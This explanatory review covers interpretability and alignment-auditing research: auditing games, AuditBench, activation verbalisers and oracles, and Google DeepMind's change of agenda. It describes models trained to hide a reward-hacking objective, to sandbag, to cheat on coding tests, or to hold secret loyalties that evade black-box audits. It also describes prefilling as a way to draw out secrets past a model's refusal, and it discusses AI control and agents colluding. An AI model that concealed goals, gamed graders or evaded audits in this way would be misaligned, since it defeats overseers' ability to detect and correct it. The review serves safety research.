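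In a blind audit, investigators receive the finished model, a set of tools and a limit on time or effort, and then report what they think is wrong with the model. Someone who knows what is wrong with it grades the report. Researchers can measure how much each tool adds by repeating the audit with different tools.

### A model that exploits its graders

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. Its planted flaw imitates one that could arise by accident during training. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. The scores contain errors, and a chat model might learn to exploit those errors instead of being helpful.

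*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the training worked. The model first read synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. The other five serve as a check, because a model that acts on them without being trained to is pursuing high scores in general.

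To win, investigators had to discover the model's underlying aim. Noticing a symptom of that aim, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, was not enough.

Three of the four human teams found the model's hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. One technique was to inspect which SAE features were active. The study also used black-box techniques. In one, the investigator has the model write the user's next message, because a model that has learned to hide its objective when it answers as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as someone else. In another, the investigator drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text.

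The game therefore gave evidence that model internals can help people find a hidden aim. How much they helped is less clear, because success depended heavily on access to the model's training data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team admired the study but pointed out that a small fraction of that data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a fancy semantic search. The team thought it very unclear whether this approach would work on a real case. Developers have their own training data, but they can't expect it to include documents that describe the model's hidden aim.

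A later experiment supports this concern. Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the game many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper. The successful SAE may have mainly been a complicated way to search those documents.

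### The same game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried the game with their own activation verbaliser, the natural language autoencoder described earlier. They trained the verbaliser and a new SAE on generic text that didn't mention the Oxford paper. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original study.

Agents that could only talk to the model and use the verbaliser could find the root cause. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the verbaliser's descriptions of the activations across the answer. Some of these descriptions referred to the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the game. It had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

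This is the strongest evidence from an auditing game that a tool for reading internals can find something new without the incriminating documents. But the researchers had advantages that a real auditor would lack. They trained the verbaliser on a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. A verbaliser trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but never reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown flaw could not know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the earlier grading rules to give more credit to evidence from internals. That was reasonable, since the old rules were written with training data in mind, but it makes the new results hard to compare with the old ones.

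The verbaliser mostly helped agents connect a habit to its cause. It did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, search alone worked well and adding the verbaliser did not improve results. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than these agents. They tended to search the data from the later stages and overlook the Oxford paper.

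### Secret words and prefilled answers

In some auditing games, investigators look for something simpler than a hidden aim. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained "Taboo" models to give clues about a secret word without revealing it, and an investigator wins by naming the word.

Prefilling, a simple black-box method, is very effective at drawing out secrets of this kind. If the investigator starts the model's answer with "My secret word is", the most likely continuation is the word itself, and the model is already past the point where it would normally decline to answer. Google DeepMind's team, some of whose members worked on the study, later described prefilling as the state of the art for eliciting secret knowledge. The team originally expected working with model internals to be inherently more rigorous, but no longer thinks so.

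Internal methods can also find the word. An activation oracle, a kind of activation verbaliser, answers questions about another model's activations, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes them without a prompt. Anthropic reports that investigators could give the oracle the activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and ask it for the secret word. Many competing techniques needed custom set-ups or tuning. The researchers had trained the oracle on the original model, before anyone planted the secret, so its training included no activations from the modified model.

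But an oracle, like other verbalisers, may answer from what it learned in training rather than from the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test on censored facts with an oracle fine-tuned from a Qwen model. The oracle had already learned the facts, and it gave them more readily when the researchers supplied no activations, so a correct answer was not evidence that it had read the activations.

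*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a better check. Researchers give the oracle activations from the same words in two contexts, such as "bank" after a passage about rivers and after one about loans. The oracle should give different answers if it is reading the activations rather than guessing from the words. Improved training raised oracles' scores on this check considerably.

### AuditBench

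A game with one planted flaw can show whether a tool can work, but it gives little evidence of how often it does. AuditBench ran each tool 16 times on each of 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses, and AuditBench counted the audit as a success if any of them was right.

The most successful tools were black-box methods with what the researchers call scaffolding. A second AI model wrote many different prompts, ran them all and returned the answers, so the agent didn't have to think of good prompts itself.

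| What the agent had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were an SAE, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering vector and the logit lens, which translates activations part-way through a model into the words they would predict. Their value depended on how the researchers had made the model:

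| How the model learned the flaw | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Standard | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Standard | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Tougher | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Tougher | −3.8 points |

Some white-box tools were more useful than the averages show. On the easiest models (first row), white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Honesty steering did 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 per cent. That is a substantial improvement, but scaffolded text completion reached 86.6 per cent on the same models.

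One model had a bias against regulation of AI. On the easiest version of that model, the agent found the flaw in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. With the SAE it found the flaw in 8 runs, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find that flaw. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs.

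The overall score of the best tool, text completion, partly reflects how the researchers planted the flaws. In text completion, a model continues a document, and half of the models had learned their flaw from documents. The tool scored 86.6 and 82.6 per cent on those models, so its overall average of 58 per cent implies only about 31 per cent on the models trained on transcripts. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

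### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on a smaller set of models by checking whether each tool's output contained information about the flaw. Some tools passed this check but still didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent sometimes made little use of the tool it was given. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

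Other tools distracted the agent. A model steered towards honesty often reported faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. With the Petri transcripts, the agent became better at finding undue deference to users, but it found a concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

The agent could also have the right evidence and fail to understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

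The agent was partly responsible for these failures, and a more capable one might do better. The set-up also limited the tools, because the SAE, the logit lens and the oracle were run on 50 generic prompts, whereas agents in the reward-model game could apply the verbaliser to any answer that looked odd. But a developer using automated auditors needs the whole system to work, so a tool's score on its own would have been misleading.

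### Flaws that black-box methods miss

Black-box methods do not always work best. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests).

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an even clearer failure, with Qwen models trained to favour a particular party only under certain conditions. When the auditor did not know whom the models favoured, none of five black-box techniques detected the loyalty in any of them, even if the auditor was told which conditions triggered it. Petri's automated audits also could not reliably distinguish these models from ordinary ones, because the loyal behaviour never appeared in its conversations.

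Internal methods might succeed where a black-box method fails, but the failure alone doesn't show that they would. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) compared the two more directly. It tested ways of finding out what was wrong with models whose narrow training had caused emergent misalignment. Natural language autoencoders scored well above a black-box agent, and activation oracles did slightly better on average. A simpler method, which compares the model's activations before and after training and needs no verbaliser, had a higher average score than both.

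This is good evidence for using model internals, though it gives rather weak support to the most elaborate methods of doing so. The black-box score warrants some caution because black-box tools in AuditBench improved greatly with added scaffolding.

### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Comparing activations before and after training works well partly because narrow training leaves obvious traces. In the toy model from the first section, an English request for a bread recipe had the activations (2, 0, 0), and the direction for "harmful" was (0, 0.6, 0.8). Suppose someone trains the model to be malicious, and the same request now gives (2, 0.6, 0.8). The difference is exactly the harmful direction, which nothing in a bread recipe would explain, so an investigator can find the flaw without provoking bad behaviour.

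Julian Minder and colleagues found traces of this kind in real model organisms, even on text unrelated to the flaw. They also found that the traces became harder to read when the training data included unrelated material. If a flaw arose during a developer's normal training, the data that caused it would be mixed with a great deal of unrelated material.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting a flaw matters. The researchers used small models with about a billion parameters and three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever military topics came up. They planted each quirk in seven ways, six of which added it after the model's normal training was complete. The seventh was more realistic because it repeated a stage of that training with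 some of the data changed to favour the quirk.

A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. Most appeared at rates within 6 percentage points of the realistic version's. The researchers then tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a related method.

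The results varied greatly between models that behaved almost identically. No training method consistently produced the easiest quirks to detect, but quirks from the realistic method were often harder to read than the others. The researchers also trained a clean model of a different design on conversations with one of the quirky models. The clean model learned the quirk, and the internal methods were generally far worse at finding it there. SAEs gave so little useful information that the researchers left them out of the main results.

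AuditBench's results vary in a similar way. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent of audits of the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 flaws, so the difference came from how the researchers had trained the models. A tool that succeeds in 50 per cent of audits on one set of model organisms could easily do half as well on another, and nobody knows which set is most like a model that develops a flaw on its own.

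Real audits may also lack a clean model for comparison. If a flaw developed gradually, the model may already have had it before the last stage of training. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found that an activation oracle trained on a model with some unwanted behaviour became unreliable at detecting the same behaviour in other models. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies similar blind spots, where the activations contain a particular concept but the oracle fails to report it. This does not seem to happen every time, since the verbaliser that succeeded in the reward-model game started as a copy of the flawed model and still described the flaw.

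### Behaviour that nobody planted

The most realistic test so far is the prompt-editing study by Karvonen and colleagues, which used odd behaviour from ordinary conversations instead of planted flaws. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, typically 2 to 9. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range but did not describe how the code used them. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

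Each such experiment provides a question with a known answer, which is whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The researchers counted the answer as yes if the change shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if the shift was at most 15 points. They gave these questions to AI agents that could read the conversation. Some agents could also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times.

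The tools did not improve the agents' predictions for either target model, whether the agents were based on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, without success. Members of the team had helped develop both the oracle and the autoencoder, so they had good reason to want the tools to work.

The tools influenced the agents, but the gains and losses cancelled out. For the randomNum mistake, the autoencoder's description of the model as probably generating a number between min and max pointed the agent towards the misleading names. In other cases the output missed the cause or suggested a wrong one. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could usually see those in the conversation. It needed the connection between them, and the autoencoder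 described one as causing the other for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that actually altered the behaviour.

This helps explain why the same tools had done better in auditing games. A planted secret stands out in the activations. In a Taboo game, for example, an agent can look for a concept that is active although nobody has mentioned it. When the behaviour arises naturally, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt and so doesn't stand out.

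The negative result has limits. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. A model might internally represent an intention to deceive more clearly than confusion about variable names. The agents also could not steer the target by changing its activations, because that would have been too close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The study therefore provides little evidence about steering, and it leaves open whether these tools can detect what a model represents when no change of prompt could reveal it. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable for that purpose, but they recommend treating any causal claim based on them as only suggestive.

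### What would count as success?

A convincing success would involve a serious flaw that nobody had planted, in a model that a developer intended to use. Investigators with access to the model's internals would find the flaw, and equally skilled investigators with the same time and budget but no such access would miss it. Someone would then confirm the finding by another method, for instance by tracing the flaw to some of the training data and showing that retraining without that data removes it.

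The method would also have to raise few false alarms on sound models. Suppose 5 models in 100 have a dangerous hidden aim. An audit that catches 60 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of the others would flag 3 dangerous models and 19 sound ones, so only 14 per cent of its warnings would be right. If it raised false alarms on 2 per cent of sound models instead, 61 per cent of its warnings would be right. AuditBench can't measure the false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted flaw and the agent knows this. The study of secret loyalty did include three models that weren't trained to have one, and its techniques raised no false alarms on them.

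The closest thing to a real success may be a case from Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder on these conversations and found that the model had represented the user as a native speaker of the other language well before it switched. This led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Nobody had planted the flaw, and the training data confirmed the explanation.

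However, the flaw was not dangerous, and the internal evidence may not have been necessary. Karvonen and colleagues examined this case and three others from the same research, including the one in which Opus 4.6 misreported a calculator's result. In each case, a Claude Opus model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A guess still needs checking, and a good explanation is easier to recognise once someone has found it. But Anthropic's published audits seldom compare the tools' findings with such guesses, so readers usually can't tell how much the tools added to what a careful person would have concluded from the transcript.

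## How have research groups changed their agendas and their measures of progress?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has explained its change of direction in unusual detail. In a 2024 progress update, the team still graded its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by loss recovered and number of active features, which it called cheap metrics. Having AI systems describe and score the features added some information, but the team warned that this might introduce systematic biases.

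SAEs then performed worse than simpler methods on most practical tasks, and in March 2025 the team made them a lower priority. By the end of the year, the team had also given up the larger aim behind SAEs, which was to reverse-engineer models almost completely.

### Nanda's change of mind

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained his change of view in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. When he joined the field four or five years earlier, Olah's work on image models had persuaded him that researchers might be able to work out what every neuron did. He had also studied a small network trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 gives 2. He examined its weights and found that it had learned an algorithm based on Fourier transforms, which describe patterns as sums of waves. The algorithm struck him as unexpectedly beautiful, and he thought researchers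 might eventually understand everything important in a language model too.

By 2025 he had decided that language models were too messy for that. To show from a model's internals that it isn't deceptive, researchers would have to understand so much of the model that the part they didn't understand couldn't contain deception, and he saw no realistic way to understand that much. He said he used to think there was a low chance that interpretability was "an incredibly big deal", and now thought there was a high chance that it was "a medium big deal".

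This change doesn't necessarily imply a lower estimate of the field's value. Suppose complete understanding would be worth 100 units and a set of partial tools would be worth 10. A 5 per cent chance of the first and a 50 per cent chance of the second both have an expected value of 5. The change matters more for which projects researchers choose. According to a summary by his interviewer, Wiblin, Nanda did not want massive cuts to investment in the field, although he thought it was probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

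The summary describes the more modest goal as picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time and relying on other safeguards to catch what is missed. Such a tool would still miss a given concept about 19 per cent of the time. Three safeguards that each missed 19 per cent of dangers would all miss the same danger 0.7 per cent of the time if they failed independently, but 19 per cent of the time if they failed on the same cases.

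Nanda also gave Wiblin an example of an impressive result with more than one explanation. David Bau's group had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit had changed more than one memorised sentence. But when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, an edited model could also answer "Rome". The edit had apparently left the original fact in place and added a very strong signal for Rome that drowned out Paris. Questions about the tower alone could not distinguish this from a change to the stored fact, because both predict the same answers.

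He thought research on removing dangerous knowledge had the same problem, and joked that the field of "unlearning" should rename itself "knowledge suppression". The difference matters if a developer releases a model's weights, because it is much easier to restore suppressed knowledge than to recreate knowledge that has been removed.

### The agenda announced in December 2025

When the team announced its pragmatic approach, it lowered its goal but widened its scope. It had previously concentrated on work that used a model's internals and also aimed to understand the model. It would now do either:

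| | Aims to understand the model | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses internals** | Tracing circuits, studying SAE features | Steering a model so that it doesn't notice a test, monitoring it with probes |
| **Doesn't use internals** | Reading its written reasoning, prefilling its answers | Most ordinary machine learning |

The team accepted that much of this was not mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, and thought the label unimportant.

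The Google DeepMind team set out what it wanted researchers to work on in a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The team described interpretability as good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak on completeness and precision. It therefore chose goals that don't require high-confidence explanations of a whole model.

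One of those goals is what the team calls the science of misalignment. If a model adds a security vulnerability to important monitoring code, for example, the developer needs to know whether the model was scheming or confused, and needs strong evidence to persuade others to take serious action. The team calls this narrow incrimination, as opposed to universal exoneration, because investigators have to explain only one act, not rule out every possible bad one. The team admits that this is an easier problem. Solving it does not tell a developer what to do about a model that seems aligned but could be deceptive.

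The post's main research areas were:

| Area | What researchers would do |
|---|---|
| Model biology | Find out what drove a particular behaviour, such as apparent sabotage |
| Monitoring | Build better probes for misuse, deception and scheming |
| Directing training | Use internals to influence what a model learns |
| Reasoning models | Explain answers that depend on long written reasoning |
| Automation | Build AI agents that do interpretability research |
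| AI psychology | Test whether human ideas such as goals and beliefs apply to models |
| Model diffing | Compare two models to see what training changed |
| Data-centric interpretability | Find patterns in large collections of transcripts |
| Proxy tasks and unusual behaviour | Find things in real models that are worth studying |
| Applied interpretability | Make tools that people outside the field choose to use |

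The team considered reasoning models especially neglected. Standard methods for tracing circuits study one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. A model with about 50 layers can do roughly 100 steps of computation in a row during one pass. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, it can do about 100,000 steps. Studying only the pass that produces the final answer might show only the model copying a number it wrote earlier.

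One solution is to study individual sentences in the model's reasoning. Researchers have the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If it reaches the right answer 40 times without the sentence and 75 times with it, the sentence raised its chance of success by about 35 percentage points. This method requires no access to activations, but it can show researchers which part of the reasoning to examine more closely.

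### What the team has done since

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) covers nearly two years of work by Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, which includes the interpretability researchers. Shah and Farquhar write that the team now focuses more on getting its work into production. The interpretability researchers' main contribution to production was the set of probes that help prevent misuse of Gemini. Adding probes was complex because it affected many parts of the company's infrastructure, so it helped that Google had started preparing well before it needed them.

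The first achievement Shah and Farquhar list, however, concerns a black-box method, monitoring a model's written reasoning. They think their team helped persuade the field that this reasoning is worth preserving, after it had been seen as too unreliable to use. They argue that the reasoning is often misleading on easy tasks because the model could have answered without it. On a sufficiently hard task, they argue, the model has to write down its intermediate steps, so the text should contain information a monitor can use. The team tested this argument experimentally, but its claim to have helped change the field's view rests only on its own impression.

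A major goal of the team's interpretability work is now to prepare for a new kind of model that could remove this advantage. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, for example, produces text by revising it over many rounds, and passes lists of numbers as well as words from one round to the next. The team has proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the amount of step-by-step computation a model can do before it has to produce something readable. The higher it is, the more a model could work out without showing it in its text. Unlike an SAE's reconstruction error, this measure is obviously connected to a safety problem.

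The team also continued to study evaluation awareness, and one result complicates the findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shah and Farquhar report that in some tests Gemini behaved worse when it recognised that it was being tested, because it interpreted the test as measuring strategic ability rather than alignment. Suppressing a model's awareness of tests could therefore make it look better or worse. For other tests, the team built honeypots from real uses of its models, which makes them harder to recognise as tests. The team does not expect these honeypots to catch very competent schemers, but they might catch early ones.

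The team seems to have followed many of its own rules. It compared probes with other monitors, stopped the shutdown investigation when simple methods had answered the question, and built agents that compare models before and after a safety technique. The agents are a good example of applied work because researchers on several other alignment projects have used them.

Some of its work fits the rules less well. The team released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, after making SAEs a lower priority. It justified the release as infrastructure for outside researchers, which its approach allows, but the value of that infrastructure depends on what those researchers achieve with it. Shah and Farquhar list more than 70 pieces of outside work that the safety team advised, but they do not say how many directions the interpretability researchers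 dropped or how long they took to drop them, so it is hard to judge how strictly the team applies its two-week limit.

### Where other groups have and haven't moved

Anthropic has moved towards practical uses while continuing basic research. Alongside its audits, it published research in July 2026 on what it calls the J-space, a set of concepts that a model has ready to put into words even if it doesn't write them. Anthropic called this "a practically useful tool", but it also examined the broader question of whether anything in Claude resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information conscious in people.

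Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment, explain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the researchers found the J-space by measuring how strongly each internal activation affects the model's eventual words, averaged over many contexts. The J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer's activations, so studying it still gives a very partial account of the model.

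To test the role of the J-space, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in it while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in Spanish. This suggests that the model uses the J-space for deliberate reasoning and that more automatic abilities work without it.

Some of the results concern safety. When the model received invented search results, its J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fraud", which did not necessarily appear in its answer. The J-space of deliberately misaligned models contained signs of deception. The researchers also developed a way to improve a model's alignment by training the contents of its J-space directly. These results would satisfy Google DeepMind's demand for predictions about behaviour, but they don't show whether the J-space would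 be more useful to an auditor than a probe or a careful reading of the transcript.

Nanda contributed to the same commentary and independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. His replication is a useful check on research about a closed model. It also shows that Nanda, who leads the pragmatic team, still takes part in basic science when he thinks a result is worth checking.

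OpenAI has not made the same shift. It relies heavily on monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it has also trained small language models with most of their connections removed to make the circuits easier to trace. That work is closer to the older aim of reverse-engineering. The UK AI Security Institute's work is more immediately practical. It tests models before release and has worked with Google DeepMind on the difficulties of monitoring AI agents in real deployments. Bau, an academic, still argues for curiosity-driven research.

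Estimates of how many people work on each approach are rough. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on the pragmatic agenda. Nanda had told Wiblin that the whole field had grown to a couple of hundred people. If that meant 200 full-time researchers, the pragmatic share would be 15 to 30 per cent.

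That share could easily be wrong, because the two figures come from different sources and may count different people. The review's sample of names for the agenda includes Amodei, the philosopher David Chalmers, and Lee Sharkey, who is better known for work on decomposing networks. The review also counts Anthropic's original auditing game, published nine months before Google DeepMind announced its new approach, so some of this work had already begun under other names. And we can't tell from a single 2025 estimate whether researchers switched to this agenda after the announcement. Google DeepMind's team believes it influenced the field significantly, but in its announcement it said it thought most interpretability researchers were not taking a pragmatic approach.

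### Letting AI agents do the research

A measurable target also makes it easier to hand research over to AI systems. An agent can try a method, read the score and try again, but not if the only test of success is whether a person finds an explanation enlightening. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Google Deepmind* lists automated alignment research as the work of one of the company's safety engineering teams. The companion post recommended investing in interpretability agents before AI advances too fast for people to keep up.

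Automation makes flaws in a proxy task more dangerous, because an agent can try far more methods than a person can. If a useless method has a 1 per cent chance of passing a test by luck and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries 100 such methods overnight has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false success. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping a second set of tasks that the agent never sees and testing only its best method on them, but that doesn't protect against a flaw that both sets share.

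Agents may also be untrustworthy. Google DeepMind's team recognises that a very capable model might collude with the model it is investigating, the same worry Olah had about using AI to interpret AI. The team suggests giving agents narrow tasks and using weaker models that people have more reason to trust.

### Common benchmarks

Until recently, groups often tested their methods on different models and tasks, so their results were hard to compare. Two shared benchmarks have made comparison easier.

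SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, including Nanda and Marks, grades SAEs with eight kinds of test. Some use the older measures of reconstruction and interpretability. Others test how well an SAE separates concepts or helps with practical tasks such as unlearning.

One flaw it tests for is feature absorption, which the toy model can illustrate. An SAE that described the question about poison in a stew as "cooking 2, harmful 3" had a loss of 0.2, all of it from the sparsity penalty. The SAE could instead learn a single feature for "poisoned food" that points in the combined direction. It would reproduce the activations just as well with one feature, so its loss would be 0.1. The "harmful" feature would not activate on this question, although it would still activate on other harmful requests. Someone using that feature to detect harmful requests would miss this one, even though the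 SAE had a perfect reconstruction and a better sparsity score.

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs and found that those with better scores on the older measures did not reliably perform better in practice. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, scored slightly worse on those measures but was much better at separating concepts. Researchers using only the older measures would probably have rejected it.

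The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers a wider range of methods. One part tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance, and the benchmark measures how well the model performs a task using only the highest-ranked ones. If the method is good, the model needs few connections to reproduce its original behaviour.

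The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate result. To add 27 and 35, for example, a model might add 7 and 5, carry a 1 and get 62. Researchers replace the activations thought to hold the carry with those from a sum without a carry, such as 21 + 35. If the method found the right place, the model should now answer 52. A method trained with labels for the intermediate result did best on this test, and SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. This agrees with the evidence from practical tasks that SAEs have little advantage when researchers already know what they are looking for.

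These benchmarks measure different things, and none of them directly measures a reduction in catastrophic risk:

| Measure | What a better result shows | Connection to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and sparsity | The SAE copies activations more closely or with fewer features | Very indirect |
| SAEBench | The SAE's features are more interpretable, better separated or more useful | Some, mostly through unlearning |
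| MIB | The method finds circuits or intermediate results more accurately | Indirect, because the tasks are ordinary ones such as arithmetic |
| AuditBench | A tool helps an AI agent find more planted flaws | Closer, if real flaws resemble planted ones |
| Use in a product | A developer thinks the tool is worth running | Close for present misuse, uncertain for future systems |

The last measure is the hardest to manipulate by choosing convenient tasks, because a tool has to be affordable and work on real traffic. Google DeepMind adds the condition that users must be judging whether the tool is worth having, since adoption by someone who loves interpretability or wants to look sophisticated is not useful feedback. Orgad and colleagues propose judging research by the decisions it enables. That measure is also hard to manipulate through the choice of tasks, but it has a similar limit, because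 a developer can base a decision on a tool that is wrong.

A better measure would be how much an internal method adds to a complete set of safeguards against a hostile model. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards for models that may be working against their developers, can measure something like this for other methods. They have a capable model try to get around the safeguards and count how often it succeeds. According to the companion post, this is harder when a safeguard uses model internals. A probe's success depends on how the model represents its intentions, and a model playing an attacker may represent them differently from one that is actually scheming. The same actions could therefore fail in the test and succeed when a scheming model takes them.

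Shah and Farquhar see a similar problem throughout research on testing alignment, where projects are usually important or tractable but not both. They consider automated auditing very tractable but aren't sure it matters for existential safety. A test that still worked on a deceptive model would be hugely important, but the team has found it very difficult even to evaluate a deception detector.

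## Is partial understanding enough for safety?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on near-complete understanding. Wiblin introduced his interview with Nanda by calling the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks it is too soon to give up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post from December 2025, he argues that researchers should still try to fully understand how neural networks work.

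The two sides disagree about how much safety can come from understanding only part of a model, and about whether researchers could understand the rest in time. Few people on either side want the other's work to stop.

### Gao's case

Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may be either well-intentioned or scheming. It would help in the same way a debugger helps a programmer. A programmer who looks for a bug by printing a few values learns a little from each run and can build up a misleading picture. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect it directly, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once.

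Gao also expects very capable AI to look very different from present models. People who fix software by changing settings until it works don't know when it will break again, but if they understand the fault, they can judge which changes might bring it back. Gao thinks the same is true of methods for making AI safe, and that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point.

Nobody has a precise definition of full understanding, but Gao argues that researchers can still measure progress towards it. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers write down when the feature should be active, use that to predict its activity, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the explanation is good, the model works as well as before. To test an explanation of a circuit, researchers can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that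 should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if the toy model's refusals depend only on its harmfulness score, it should still refuse after researchers swap in activations from a different request with the same score.

Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these measures, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao sees this as a sign that the field has plenty of targets and room to improve. It also shows how far away full understanding is. He adds that researchers have little reason to adopt stricter tests, because those tests make their results look less impressive.

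His evidence of progress is that circuits have become much simpler. A well-known circuit from 2022 explained how a small language model works out who received something in a sentence with two names. It contained more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. It left out the model's other main type of layer. Gao's group can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in models it designed to be easier to understand.

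### Models with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, each neuron has so many connections that a person tracing one computation soon has to follow thousands of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code with most connections removed. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, removing more as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained, so a neuron that could have read from 2,000 places would read from about two.

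They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations of a program. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task with every other component fixed at its average value (mean ablation). The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall error. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

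One of these circuits closes quoted text, which in Python must end with the same kind of quotation mark it started with. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type.

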